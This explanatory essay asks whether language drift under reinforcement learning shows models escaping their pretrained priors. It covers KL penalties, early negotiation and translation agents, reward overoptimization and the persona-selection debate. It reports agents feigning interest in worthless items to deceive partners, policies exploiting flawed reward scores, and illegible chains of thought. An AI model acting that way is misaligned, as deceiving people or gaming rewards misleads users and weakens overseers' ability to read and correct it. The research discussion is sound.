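# Does language drift show that reinforcement learning escapes pretrained priors at frontier scale?

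## What would it mean for reinforcement learning to escape a pretrained prior?

A language model is a program that, given some text, assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In pretraining, the first stage of building one, developers adjust its weights (internal numbers) until it predicts the next token well across an enormous collection of text, most of it written by humans. The resulting base model can continue a recipe, a proof or a forum argument roughly as the people who wrote its data would have. Its pretrained prior is the set of probabilities it assigns to texts and behaviours at this point.

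Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining and gives the model no text to imitate. The model writes its own attempt at a task, called a rollout, and a scoring procedure assigns it a number, called the reward. The score might come from a program that checks a mathematical answer, or from a second model that predicts human ratings. Researchers call the model being trained a policy, which is a probability distribution over what it will write or do in a given situation. The simplest rule for improving a policy is REINFORCE. It subtracts a baseline (roughly the usual reward in that situation) from the rollout's reward, then adjusts the weights to make every token in the rollout more probable if the difference is positive and less probable if it is negative. Most later methods belong to the policy-gradient family, which refines this idea. The rule has no term that favors English, and it makes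 a token in a successful rollout more probable whether or not that token contributed to the success.

*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) describes two kinds of drift, using invented messages that are supposed to mean "2 elephants and 1 lion". Structural drift is a loss of grammar and normal vocabulary. For example, two programs that only need to understand each other might settle on "floopy globber". Semantic drift is a change in the meanings of familiar words. If the programs' designers add a penalty for un-English text, the message might become "democracy is a political system", which is good English but doesn't tell an outsider what it is supposed to mean. Although these messages are made up, the translation models in the same paper started out in ordinary English and drifted away from it.

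Some people take language drift to show that optimization can carry a model away from everything it absorbed from human text, including its goals and its ways of solving problems. Whether that follows depends a good deal on what "away" means.

### How strong is a prior?

The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). For a trained policy P and a base model Q it is

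KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) ).

To estimate the KL divergence of the trained model from the base model, one samples texts from the trained model, divides each text's probability under the trained model by its probability under the base model, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. Natural logarithms give the result in nats. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, interpret the divergence as the evidence an observer should expect to gather, from watching the trained model, that it is the trained model and not the base model.

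KL divergence from the base model can stay small when a model drops much of what it used to do, but it is large when the model regularly does something the base model almost never did. A model that drops half of its former outputs, measured by probability, and keeps the rest in proportion has moved by only 0.7 nats. Keeping only the best hundredth moves it by 4.6 nats. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how much optimization a policy had undergone by its KL from the starting model, and found that this KL rose steadily throughout reinforcement learning.

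Many training recipes put this distance into the objective. The policy should maximize

average reward − β · KL(policy ‖ reference model),

where the reference is the model as it stood before reinforcement learning and β sets the price of a nat in units of reward. The idea is older than large language models; RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* traces it to work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues in 2017.

The objective has an exact solution, and a short argument gets there. At the optimum, the quantity r(y) − β · log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) must come out the same for every response y, where r is the reward, π the new probability and π₀ the old one. If it were higher for one response than for another, moving a little probability across would raise the total. Solving for π gives

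π(y) = π₀(y) · exp( r(y) / β ) / Z,

with Z a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The new probability is proportional to the prior times exp(reward/β). Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this has the form of Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and the reward in the role of evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) applies the same formula both to training on human preferences and to training on automatically checked answers.

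Suppose a base model shows some behaviour once in a million attempts, and this behaviour earns 1 more unit of reward than any alternative, with all alternatives earning the same. At β = 0.1, the formula multiplies the behaviour's odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which raises its probability to roughly 2%. At β = 0.05, the multiplier is e²⁰, or about 485 million, and the probability is 99.8%. The probability reaches 50% near β = 0.072, where the multiplier is about a million, enough to offset the prior.

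The switch is sudden because the prior enters through its logarithm, so even a one-in-a-million behaviour carries only a modest penalty at the optimum. Adopting that behaviour completely means a divergence from the prior of ln(1,000,000), or about 14 nats. At β = 0.05 the penalty is 0.69, which is less than the gain of 1, so full adoption is worthwhile. At β = 0.1 the penalty would be 1.38, so the optimum gives the behaviour only a small probability.

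A prior can, however, put a behaviour practically out of reach. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes a search for 133-token strings that a reward model would score highly. The chat model Llama 2 assigned the best string found a log-probability of about −1,340 nats, or roughly −10 nats per token, which is about what random tokens would get. A policy that wrote this string just 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from Llama 2, nearly as much as full adoption of the one-in-a-million behaviour requires, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. Two behaviours can therefore both be "unlikely under the prior" while the KL divergence needed to adopt them differs by a factor of a hundred.

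An experiment by Cohen and colleagues suggests that some inhuman behavior requires only a small KL divergence from the pretrained model. They had a base model, Mixtral, play a student in a written conversation, and trained a second policy to play the teacher, rewarding it for positive sentiment in the student's replies. The architecture capped the teacher's total KL divergence from Mixtral at 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token episode. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Nearly all the KL divergence came from the first few silences, because after those the base model also predicted more silence. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared transcripts, it preferred the untrained teacher about 89% of the time.

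Ten nats corresponds to odds of one in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers repeatedly answer with silence in even that share of real teaching conversations. They argue that a careful predictor in an unfamiliar situation must leave some probability on *simple* behaviour, however strange, and that a reward-seeking policy can exploit this. They also prove a version of this for an idealized predictor, Solomonoff induction. After an unprecedented event, there is a policy with near-maximal reward whose KL divergence from the predictor depends on how simple the event and the reward are to describe. The KL limit that developers could safely allow grows as the predictor learns from more human data, but extremely slowly. No real model is a Solomonoff inductor, and Cohen and colleagues say that both their base model and their training were too weak to test the theorem directly. Still,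 the silent teacher is hard to reconcile with the idea that a prior learned from humans keeps behaviour human by default. The example also shows how a per-token average can mislead, since 20 nats over 256 tokens is less than a tenth of a nat per token.

### The optimum is not what training reaches

All of this describes the best possible policy under the objective. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that nobody computes that policy for a large language model, because that would require enumerating every possible response. Developers instead run an approximate method such as PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, for a finite time, so the result can miss the optimum in either direction.

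Training can fall short of what the formula predicts because policy-gradient methods reinforce only what the model samples. If a run draws 100,000 rollouts on the relevant tasks, a one-in-a-million behaviour has about a 10% chance of appearing at all, and if it never appears, training cannot reinforce it. The prior is then a much stronger constraint than the formula's figure in nats suggests. A behaviour is easier to reach if it breaks into steps that are each rewarded. If three habits each have a probability of one in a hundred, their probabilities also multiply to one in a million, but training can find the habits one after another within a few hundred rollouts.

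Training can also produce changes that the optimum would not include. Under the formula, two responses with equal reward keep their original relative odds, so wording that doesn't increase reward should stay as it was. If a model fills its text with odd words that serve no apparent purpose, either the words increase reward in some way that is hard to see, or the training process introduced them by accident. These explanations imply quite different things about the power of optimization, but the drifted text looks the same in both cases.

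As the penalty coefficient β shrinks toward zero, the optimum concentrates on the highest-scoring responses, and the prior stops mattering except for responses it rules out completely. Korbak and colleagues stress that this collapse does not require a faulty reward. Even if the reward measured human preferences perfectly, the unpenalized optimum would be a model that writes only the top-scoring text. Without a penalty, any remaining influence of the prior comes through the path training takes and the point where it stops.

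### Four things that could escape

"Escaping the prior" runs together at least four claims, which need different evidence.

Changes in wording are the easiest to check, either by measuring the probability the base model assigns to the new text or by reading it. A nonsense phrase like "floopy globber" would stand out immediately.

Changes in word meaning are harder to detect, because each sentence may look normal. The base model would assign an ordinary probability to "democracy is a political system". To detect the change, someone has to work out what role the sentence now plays in the system that uses it.

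A model's problem-solving strategy is separate from the language it uses to explain it. A model might explain in clear English a method that its base model would never have produced in any feasible number of attempts, or it might write near-gibberish while carrying out a textbook procedure. How rare the strategy was before reinforcement learning also matters. Raising a method's frequency from one attempt in fifty to nearly every attempt is sharpening, which makes good behaviour that the base model already had more common. The silent teacher falls somewhere between sharpening and a method the base model would never have produced, since Mixtral gave silence a small but usable probability. Researchers who disagree about whether reinforcement learning "creates" strategies often seem to disagree about how rare a strategy must have been to count as created.

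A model's goals are the outcomes its behaviour tends to bring about across many situations, including ones unlike its training. These goals can change without any change in the model's wording. KL divergence can't show whether they have changed either, since the same 14 nats could come from a new abbreviation, a new proof technique or a new habit of deceiving the user.

### The argument from language drift

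With these distinctions in hand, the argument has four premises:

1. Reinforcement learning has moved language models off ordinary human language.
2. In those cases optimization overcame a pretrained prior that favoured human language.
3. What happened to language can also happen to strategies and goals.
4. Frontier training applies more optimization than the cases in question did.

The conclusion is that long frontier runs should be expected to carry models' strategies and goals away from what they learned from human text.

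Premise 1 has the most direct support, including the early dialogue agents and the peculiar vocabulary of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) found further evidence in the text that reasoning models write before they answer. For R1, R1-Zero and QwQ, this text often included nonsense phrases and stray foreign characters, yet the answers that followed were coherent. Anthropic's Claude models were notably more legible.

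The argument predates most of that evidence. In *o1 is a bad idea* (2024), the AI safety researcher Abram Demski objected to OpenAI's first reasoning model because its training rewards any pattern that leads to better answers, so in principle the model could learn a new internal language. He quoted a quip by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, that you can tell the reinforcement learning is done properly "when the models cease to speak English in their chain of thought". Demski also feared that this kind of training brings developers closer to having to specify human values exactly right. He attributed both problems to the shift toward reward, rather than inferring the second from language drift.

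In *How does reinforcement learning affect models* (April 2026), the LessWrong user humanityfirst infers from language drift that strong reinforcement learning escapes the pretrained prior. The post argues against the idea that reinforcement learning merely selects among human-like characters the model can already play. If that idea were right, humanityfirst argues, reasoning should stay broadly human-like, but under enough pressure it becomes less readable, so strong reinforcement learning must be doing something else. The post calls this the "clearest evidence" available. It does not specify where the change from selecting characters to something more alien would begin, or how anyone would measure it.

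*The Persona Selection Model*, by three researchers at Anthropic, is the fullest statement of the opposing view. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) hold that a base model learns to simulate many characters, and that later training mostly selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They expect this partly because models may learn little that is fundamentally new after pretraining. They also argue that a model that can already simulate goal-directed people can easily use that ability to pursue goals itself, and that training will tend to reuse the ability before building anything from scratch. Their evidence from inside the models is that the features interpretability researchers find in a base model usually represent similar concepts after post-training, and that a direction in the model's activations that marks Assistant-like characters exists before post-training.

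Marks and colleagues predict that a model's chain of thought will stay legible rather than drift if the model treats it as something the Assistant is thinking. If the model treats it as scratch work behind the simulation, their account makes no clear prediction. This weakens the inference in the LessWrong post, because illegible reasoning counts against persona selection only in the first case, and nobody has established which case holds. It also makes persona selection harder to test with evidence about language.

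Marks and colleagues also leave open the possibility that reinforcement learning could escape the prior. They note that networks with random initial weights have learned superhuman chess and Go from reinforcement learning alone, so goal-directed behaviour is possible with no human model behind it. They expect much larger post-training to allow more of this behaviour, but in their experience persona selection did not become a worse guide during 2025, even though post-training grew a great deal that year. Anthropic's short summary of the work, *persona selection model*, gives longer and more intensive post-training as a reason the account might fail in future.

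In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal give another reason to doubt that a change in wording implies a change in goals. R1-Zero's developers did not train it to be harmless or honest, so if training easily changed a model's values, it should have done so there, yet R1-Zero's chains of thought look mostly benign. Most of the misalignment Clymer and colleagues had seen resembled either characters from the pretraining data or behaviour that training had rewarded. R1-Zero's reasoning also often becomes illegible, so its wording seems to have changed while its goals apparently did not, though illegible text is weak evidence about goals. Clymer and colleagues limit their conclusion to current systems.

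A separate line of reply leaves goals aside and questions what the drift cases show in the first place. It comes down to four objections:

- The models were small. A network with few parameters may have only a thin grasp of English, so its loss of English may say little about a large one.
- The starting points were weak, or there were none. A model that begins from random weights, or from brief imitation of a narrow dataset, has hardly any prior to overcome.
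- The scores were exploitable. If strange text earned more reward than normal text, the episodes show what a bad score can do, and a sounder score might have left the language alone.
- The optimization was unusually heavy, in the sense that it pushed the policy further from its starting point than a sensible developer would allow.

The objections about small models and weak starts both challenge premise 2. By the formula, overcoming the prior was a minor feat if the base model had put drifted text at 14 nats, and a remarkable one if it had put it at 1,340. The objection about exploitable scores doesn't challenge premise 2, but it limits how far the result generalizes, since a frontier run would need a similar gap in its own rewards. The objection about heavy optimization seems at first to help the other side: if heavy optimization is what moved the early models, and frontier runs apply more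 of it, there is more reason to worry. The objection works only if "heavy" means distance from the starting model rather than computing power spent, and if frontier runs move a shorter distance despite their size.

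## How did the early agents drift, and how strong was their prior?

Researchers first saw language drift in pairs of small neural networks that exchanged messages to bargain or solve a task together. Most were recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time and carry forward a running summary (the GRU and the LSTM are two common designs). The experiments date from 2017 to 2021, and the objections about small models and weak starts apply most naturally to them.

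### The Facebook negotiators

In the best-known case, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook's AI research lab trained agents to bargain over books, hats and balls (*Deal or No Deal?*, 2017). Each agent had private values for the items, totalling 10 points, and the two had to agree in English on who got what. An agent's reward was its points from the deal, or zero if the two recorded different deals.

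The agents learned English only from 5,808 dialogues in which paid crowd workers negotiated over items such as hats. At an average of 6.6 turns per dialogue and 7.6 words per turn, that is about 290,000 words, or roughly the length of three novels. The network that produced the agents' words was a GRU with 128 units, and its word representations had no pretraining. When two copies of the imitation-trained model talked to each other, 76% of their messages repeated messages from the training data word for word.

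Lewis and colleagues then applied REINFORCE. When they updated both agents at once, the text diverged from human language, though they reported this in one sentence and gave no measurement. To keep the text human, they froze the partner at its imitation-trained weights and made one ordinary update on the human dialogues after every four reinforcement learning updates. With both changes, the model's perplexity on human messages rose only from 5.47 to 5.86. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise per token, so the increase is about 0.07 nats per token. Lewis and colleagues point out that some of it may reflect different bargaining choices rather than worse English.

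The agents' tactics changed more than their wording. The trained agent averaged 7.1 points against the frozen partner, compared with 5.4 for the imitator. Part of the gain came from rephrasing the same demand every turn, which worked better on the frozen model than on people. Some of the reward-seeking agents also pretended to want a worthless item so they could "concede" it later, although the people in the training data had generally been honest.

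The discarded runs became famous in the summer of 2017, when news outlets printed an exchange between two agents, Alice and Bob, with lines such as "balls have zero to me to me to me to me". A typical headline was IBTimes UK's *Facebook shuts down AI experiment*, and an Australian television channel spoke of an "artificial intelligence emergency". Mike Lewis told Snopes that there had been no panic and that the project was still running. His team wanted bots that could talk to people, so it stopped the runs that had drifted and changed the training. His colleague Dhruv Batra blamed the drift on there being "no reward to sticking to English language". The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) was a sober rebuttal, but it loosely attributed the gibberish to a software bug, when the reward simply had no term for English.

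According to Lewis, the odd usage appeared after thousands of conversations, which is very little training. The network was also tiny and its prior was narrow, and nobody measured the drift.

### Agents with no language to lose

The Register also mentioned the Facebook agents alongside some OpenAI agents that communicated in a kind of Morse code. The cases differ because the OpenAI agents never learned a human language, so they had no human-language prior to escape.

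The agents in *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations* (Mordatch and Abbeel, 2017) had no pretrained language prior. They were particles on a two-dimensional plane, each with a private goal such as getting another agent to move to a landmark. They could emit any of 20 abstract symbols with no preassigned meaning, and they saw no text or human demonstrations. Training still produced a small vocabulary, with separate symbols for places, actions and agents. The symbol for "go" usually came first, since the listener could start moving before it knew the destination. These results are evidence about how communication can arise, but not about whether reinforcement learning escapes a prior.

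An agent trained from scratch is still a useful comparison because it starts with no language prior. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) trained a speaker with no English to describe one of two pictures so that a listener could pick it out. On hard pairs, the listener trained alongside it chose correctly 98% of the time, while human listeners did so 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

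### The translation game

Lee and colleagues, whose "floopy globber" example illustrated structural drift earlier, used a translation game so that they could measure drift at every step. One agent translates a French sentence into English, and a second agent, which sees only the English, translates it into German. Both were one-layer GRU networks with 256 units, each first trained on its own half of the task with translated TED talks. The joint training used a different dataset, Multi30k, which has 30,000 images with captions in several languages.

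The English-writing agent learned by REINFORCE. Its reward was the log-probability that the German-writing agent gave to the correct German sentence. The German-writing agent learned by ordinary supervised training at the same time, so it could adapt to whatever messages it received. In the basic version, the reward did not favour English.

The scores below are BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human translation. The fluency reward in this table came from a language model trained on Wikipedia text.

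| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| English-writing agent frozen | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Reward for German only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Plus a reward for fluent English | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Plus a reward for matching the image | 23.65 | 27.87 |

With only the German reward, the agents' English score fell by more than half. One English message for "an old man wearing a black jacket is looking on the table" began "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table" several more times. The German output was nearly right and included the man, who was missing from the English message.

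On the TED talks, the drifted agent used more distinct tokens overall than before (4,933 against 4,657), because it avoided the most common words and spread its choices more evenly. But it repeated itself within messages, and distinct tokens per sentence fell from 17.9 to 13.6. Common words such as "to" give the partner little information about which German sentence is wanted, and a repeated noun is hard to miss. The agent also had no incentive to stop writing, so Lee and colleagues had to cap each message at the length of the French sentence.

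Rewarding fluency brought back the grammar. Lee and colleagues scored each message with a separate English language model and added its log-probability to the reward. The model was not given the French, so its score measured only fluency. Recall of the word "to" (how often the agent used it when the human reference did) rose from 22% to 55%, while recall of nouns barely changed, from 38% to 39%, and recall of adjectives fell from 32% to 21%. In the example of the old man, the message mentioned his jacket again but no longer described it as black. The agent also began adding quotation marks, which are common in language models' training text but rare in captions.

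To preserve meaning, Lee and colleagues added a separate reward for how well a message matched the image that the caption described, and adjective recall returned to 33%. Without this reward, one agent trained on the German reward wrote "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 test sentences where the human English had "child", although no training text linked the two words. Some word-swapping of this kind continued with the fluency reward, but Lee and colleagues saw none after they added the image reward.

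In the table's German column, freezing the English-writing agent, which made drift impossible, already gave about three quarters of the improvement. The versions that stayed closest to English beat the one that drifted. If a better score had required broken English, they should have done worse. The comparison is limited because BLEU on unseen captions is not the training reward, and the added rewards brought in outside knowledge about English and images. Even so, the drift looks more like damage from optimization on the way to a mediocre solution than a useful strategy.

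To encourage exploration, Lee and colleagues gave the English-writing agent an entropy bonus, which rewarded it for spreading its probability over many tokens. Such a bonus favours a flatter distribution of words, so it may also have contributed to the drift.

### Drift comes back when the remedy stops

The entropy bonus can't be the whole explanation, because the English also broke down under a different training method. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, repeated the game with the same kind of network and the same data, but replaced REINFORCE with a technique that passes the error in the German back through the English words to the agent that wrote them. In the basic run, which optimized only translation quality, English BLEU fell from 29.39 to 14.5 while German BLEU rose from 15.68 to 27.11.

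Capping the message length kept English BLEU at 23.41, so padding, such as strings of full stops, accounted for much of the apparent collapse. But the capped messages were still almost as unlike English as the uncapped ones, as measured by an independent language model. Lu and colleagues also asked 22 people to compare translations. When shown the French, the participants preferred the undrifted agent's version to the drifted agent's three times in four.

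Their remedy, seeded iterated learning, works in rounds:

1. Copy the current agent (the student) to make a teacher.
2. Train the teacher on the translation game for a few thousand steps, which lets it improve and also start to drift.
3. Have the teacher translate a batch of French sentences.
4. Train the student briefly to imitate those translations, let the German-writing agent adjust, and start again.

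The idea is that brief imitation passes on regular patterns more easily than one-off quirks, so the student picks up the teacher's improvement and drops much of its noise. The agent trained this way ended at 29.4 BLEU in English and 28.29 in German, again better on both than the agent that drifted. When Lu and colleagues stopped the rounds partway and went back to plain training, the English began to collapse at once. The pressure to drift persisted for as long as the reward ignored English, and they conclude that the drift was not an accident of an unstable starting point.

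Their follow-up, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), shows that a remedy can pass a short test and still fail later in the same run. The remedy was a simpler one, much like the Facebook team's, that mixes human text into the training throughout. It held English steady for about 150,000 steps, and then the English suddenly collapsed. Giving the human text more weight only delayed the collapse and made the German somewhat worse. The collapse came just as the updates from the two objectives began to point in opposite directions, possibly because TED talks and image captions are such different kinds of text. Using the mixture only to train the teacher, while keeping the imitation rounds, prevented the collapse.

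An appendix to the first paper has the most direct evidence on weak priors. Before the translation game, Lu and colleagues tried a toy game in which a sender describes objects with five properties in a made-up code. They taught the agents the code on only ten of the 3,125 possible objects. With more examples, the agents solved the game completely in the code they had been taught and didn't drift, so the researchers had to weaken the prior to produce drift.

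### Human sentences with new meanings

In the picture game, Lazaridou and colleagues tested priors differently, by controlling how much of the speaker the reward could change. All their speakers except the from-scratch agent started from a one-layer LSTM trained to caption synthetic scenes on roughly 48,000 captions with a vocabulary of 2,685 words. The reward was +1 if the listener picked the right picture and −1 if not, so the listener served as a learned reward model.

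When the reward could change the captioning network freely, the output degenerated into strings like "it is camping camping". A pretrained captioning model gave the original captions a log-probability of about −8 nats and the new messages about −280. This complicates the objection that the agents drifted because their prior was weak. The captioner had learned from very little text, but it still gave the drifted messages an extremely low probability. Training had no KL penalty, so that low probability didn't constrain the policy.

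With the penalty, the speaker went back to writing sentences, such as "mike is sitting on the tent". Human listeners picked the right picture 69% of the time from the penalized speaker's messages, compared with 62% from the unpenalized speaker's and 78% from the original captions.

Lazaridou and colleagues then froze the captioner, had it propose 20 captions, and used reinforcement learning to train only a separate component that chose among them. A message chosen from 20 samples can be at most 20 times as likely as it was before, so the KL divergence from the captioner could not exceed ln 20, or about 3 nats per message. People were more accurate with the chosen captions than with the original captioner's, reaching 86% for the best version. But another version sometimes used words in shifted senses, such as "tree" for the ground. Freezing the captioner preserved sentence structure, but a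 divergence of at most 3 nats still allowed some meanings to change.

In their last variation, the speaker could only choose among captions that people had written for the target picture. When the reward trained only the component that chose the caption, people understood the messages slightly better than the partner (92% against 88%). When the reward also trained both agents' image-processing networks, the partner's accuracy rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%. In one round the message was "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures, and the partner still chose correctly. The two agents had settled on an extra meaning that no human reader could recover. Better English would not have prevented this, because every message was already good English and true of the target picture.

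In *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021) isolated changes of meaning in a strategy game. An instructor network with 2.8 million parameters picks one of 500 instructions that human players had used, and an executor network with 2.4 million parameters controls the army. Both first learned to imitate people from 76,045 pairs of instructions and actions in 5,392 games. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them only for winning, and their win rate rose from 30% to 66%. During this training, the executor increasingly took "swordman" to mean "spearman". Spearmen are slightly stronger in this game, so an executor that misread the order tended to win.

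Jacob and colleagues also worked out when such drift should happen in the simplest possible case, with two messages and two actions. Let *a* be the probability that the instructor sends the message with the right human meaning, and *b* the probability that the executor reads a message in its human sense. Reward depends only on the final action, so two errors cancel out:

expected reward = ½ab + ½(1 − a)(1 − b).

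The slope with respect to *b* is proportional to *a* − ½, and the slope with respect to *a* is proportional to *b* − ½. Each agent therefore moves toward the meanings the other favors. Both end up with the human meanings if *a* + *b* starts above 1, and with the meanings swapped if it starts below 1. For example, an executor that starts out right 60% of the time will end up with the swapped meanings if its instructor starts at 30%. The weak-start objection is correct in this model, since two agents that both start better than chance never drift. But the model assumes that the swapped code earns exactly as much reward as the human one, and the swordman case shows what can happen when a misreading earns more.

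To reduce drift, the researchers trained one executor with several instructors, each playing a version of the game with different unit strengths, so that no single misreading of instructions would help in every version. Summed over unit types, the probability of building the wrong unit was 2.98 after ordinary training and 1.98 after varied training. An executor that only imitated people would also make mistakes, so neither figure is all drift. Paired with an instructor that had only imitated humans, the varied executor won 61% of games and the ordinary one 48%. Some of that gap comes from practice, because the varied executor had played three times as many games in total. When the totals were equal, the ordinary executor won 59%. More reinforcement learning on a single game had therefore made it work better with human-style instructions, contrary to a simple rule that more training causes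 more drift.

### Sorting the cases by prior

The table runs from no prior at all to the broadest one.

| Source of language before the reward | Case | What drifted | What reduced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Mordatch and Abbeel | Nothing to drift from | Not applicable |
| Ten labelled objects | Lu and colleagues, toy game | Word meanings | More examples; imitation rounds |
| 76,045 game instructions with actions | Jacob and colleagues | Word meanings | Varied games |
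| About 290,000 words of bargaining | Lewis and colleagues | Wording (unmeasured) | Frozen partner; human dialogues mixed in |
| About 48,000 captions | Lazaridou and colleagues | Grammar and meaning | KL penalty; frozen captioner |
| Translated TED talks | Lee and colleagues; Lu and colleagues | Grammar and meaning | Fluency and image rewards; imitation rounds |

Even the network in the bottom row had a much weaker start than a modern base model, which learns from trillions of tokens. Every network in the table was also small, so these experiments can't show whether drift came from the weak start or the small size. Drift has since appeared in models with about a billion parameters, which makes it hard to attribute to small size alone. A weak start is a more plausible explanation, at least for the broken grammar. No experiment from this period showed a model losing a broad command of English,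 and the toy game results suggest that a modestly better start can be enough to prevent drift.

The changes of meaning are harder to dismiss. They appeared in sentences that people had written, which were already English, so the prior over English could not prevent them. Preventing them would require preserving the link between a sentence and the situation it describes. A stronger starting point should help with that too, as the two-message model suggests, but a larger model doesn't remove the pressure on that link, which comes from training a writer together with its reader. A reasoning model that reads its own chain of thought is in much the same position, because each update changes both the writer and the reader.

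## Was the drift caused by scores that could be exploited?

Training can produce strange text in two ways. Strange text may score higher than ordinary text, as when a sentiment classifier rates a string of "amazing"s above a real compliment, and the model is then exploiting the score. Or the score may not depend on wording, and the model drifts from ordinary language because nothing keeps it there.

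When a model drifts by exploiting a flawed score, the extra reward has outweighed whatever held the model to human text. A model can also wander because its training lacks a constraint. The prior is then only a starting point, and each noisy update can carry the model a little further from it without any reward having to outweigh the prior. Wandering is therefore weak evidence that optimization can overpower a prior, although it does show that pretraining alone won't keep a model close to human text.

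One way to tell whether the model was exploiting the score is to restore ordinary language and measure the score again. It should fall if the model was exploiting it, but barely change if the language had drifted without raising the score. Most of the experiments below include a comparison close to this test, though none was designed for it.

### Summaries that scored well and read badly

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a small recurrent network to summarize news. The network first learned to imitate human summaries of about 287,000 CNN and Daily Mail articles, and was then trained with reinforcement learning using ROUGE-L as the reward. ROUGE scores measure word overlap with a human summary, and ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. It does not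 measure grammar, so a stray "In." can raise the score if the human summary has "in" at a suitable point.

Crowd workers then rated summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10, with five ratings for each summary.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE reward only | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both together | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

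The ROUGE-only model's summary of a Formula 1 report ended "The race. To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." It scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, while the imitation model's summary of the same article scored 41.58.

Adding imitation back restored readability but lost 1.29 of the 2.86 points that ROUGE training had gained. Part of the gain had therefore come from the broken text, though more than half was compatible with good English. The defects also depended on which score was rewarded. When Paulus and colleagues rewarded ROUGE-2, which counts matching pairs of adjacent words, the summaries nearly always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

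Much larger pretrained models can exploit a learned score in the same way. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) worked with GPT-3-style models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. They trained a reward model on human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, then trained policies to maximize its score minus a KL penalty. They varied the penalty to produce policies at different distances from the starting model, and asked people to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, people preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model gave higher scores to the summaries that people liked less.

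A policy with a KL of 250 nats wrote summaries such as "employee stubbornly postponees replacement citing personal reasons despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" It used much the same template for posts about a broken fridge, a secretive girlfriend and a man who wanted to take up gymnastics. The summaries were around 50 tokens long, so the KL was roughly 5 nats per token, half of what random tokens would give. Stiennon and colleagues note that the summaries still conveyed the rough gist of each post.

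Part of the reward model's known flaw is a bias toward length. When people edited a summary to make it both better and shorter, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the edited version higher 62.6% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76.4% of the time. This bias may explain why the drifted summaries were so long, but it doesn't explain why they contained the word "postponees".

This case is evidence against attributing all drift to tiny networks with little pretraining. It is consistent with blaming the score, because the score was inaccurate for exactly the text that the policy ended up writing.

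### How much optimization a learned score can take

Human ratings are expensive, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* Gao and colleagues let a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model stand in for people. They used its judgments to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and trained policies against those. The gold score first rose and then fell, and for reinforcement learning it followed

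R(d) = d(α − β log d), with d = √KL.

Here R is the gain in gold score since the start of training, and α and β are fitted constants (this β is unrelated to the coefficient of a KL penalty). The gain peaks where log d = α/β − 1 and returns to zero where log d = α/β. Between these points d grows by a factor of e, so KL grows by e², or about 7.4. If the gain peaked at 30 nats, for example, the policy would be no better than its starting model by about 220 nats. The decline is gradual at first. The policy keeps 92% of its best gain at twice the peak's KL, and 61% at four times.

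Larger proxy models had a smaller β, which moves the peak in gold score to a higher KL. Policy size mattered much less. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes, but on this evidence a bigger policy doesn't exploit a bad score any less.

These curves measure answer quality, not language, and an answer can get worse while its English stays fluent. But they hint that reinforcement learning also changes the policy in ways unrelated to the score. It used far more KL than best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. Even choosing the best of 60,000 answers corresponds to only about 10 nats. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead of KL, the two methods looked much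 more alike. They point out that a policy can change in directions that affect neither score, which adds KL but no reward. Some of the KL from reinforcement learning is probably of this kind, even when the score is exploitable.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that train the policy directly on preference comparisons, with no separate reward model to exploit. When GPT-4 judged quality, Gao and colleagues' formula fitted the results with half the error of a simple quadratic. Smaller models relied more on easy features such as length, which slightly supports the objection about small models.

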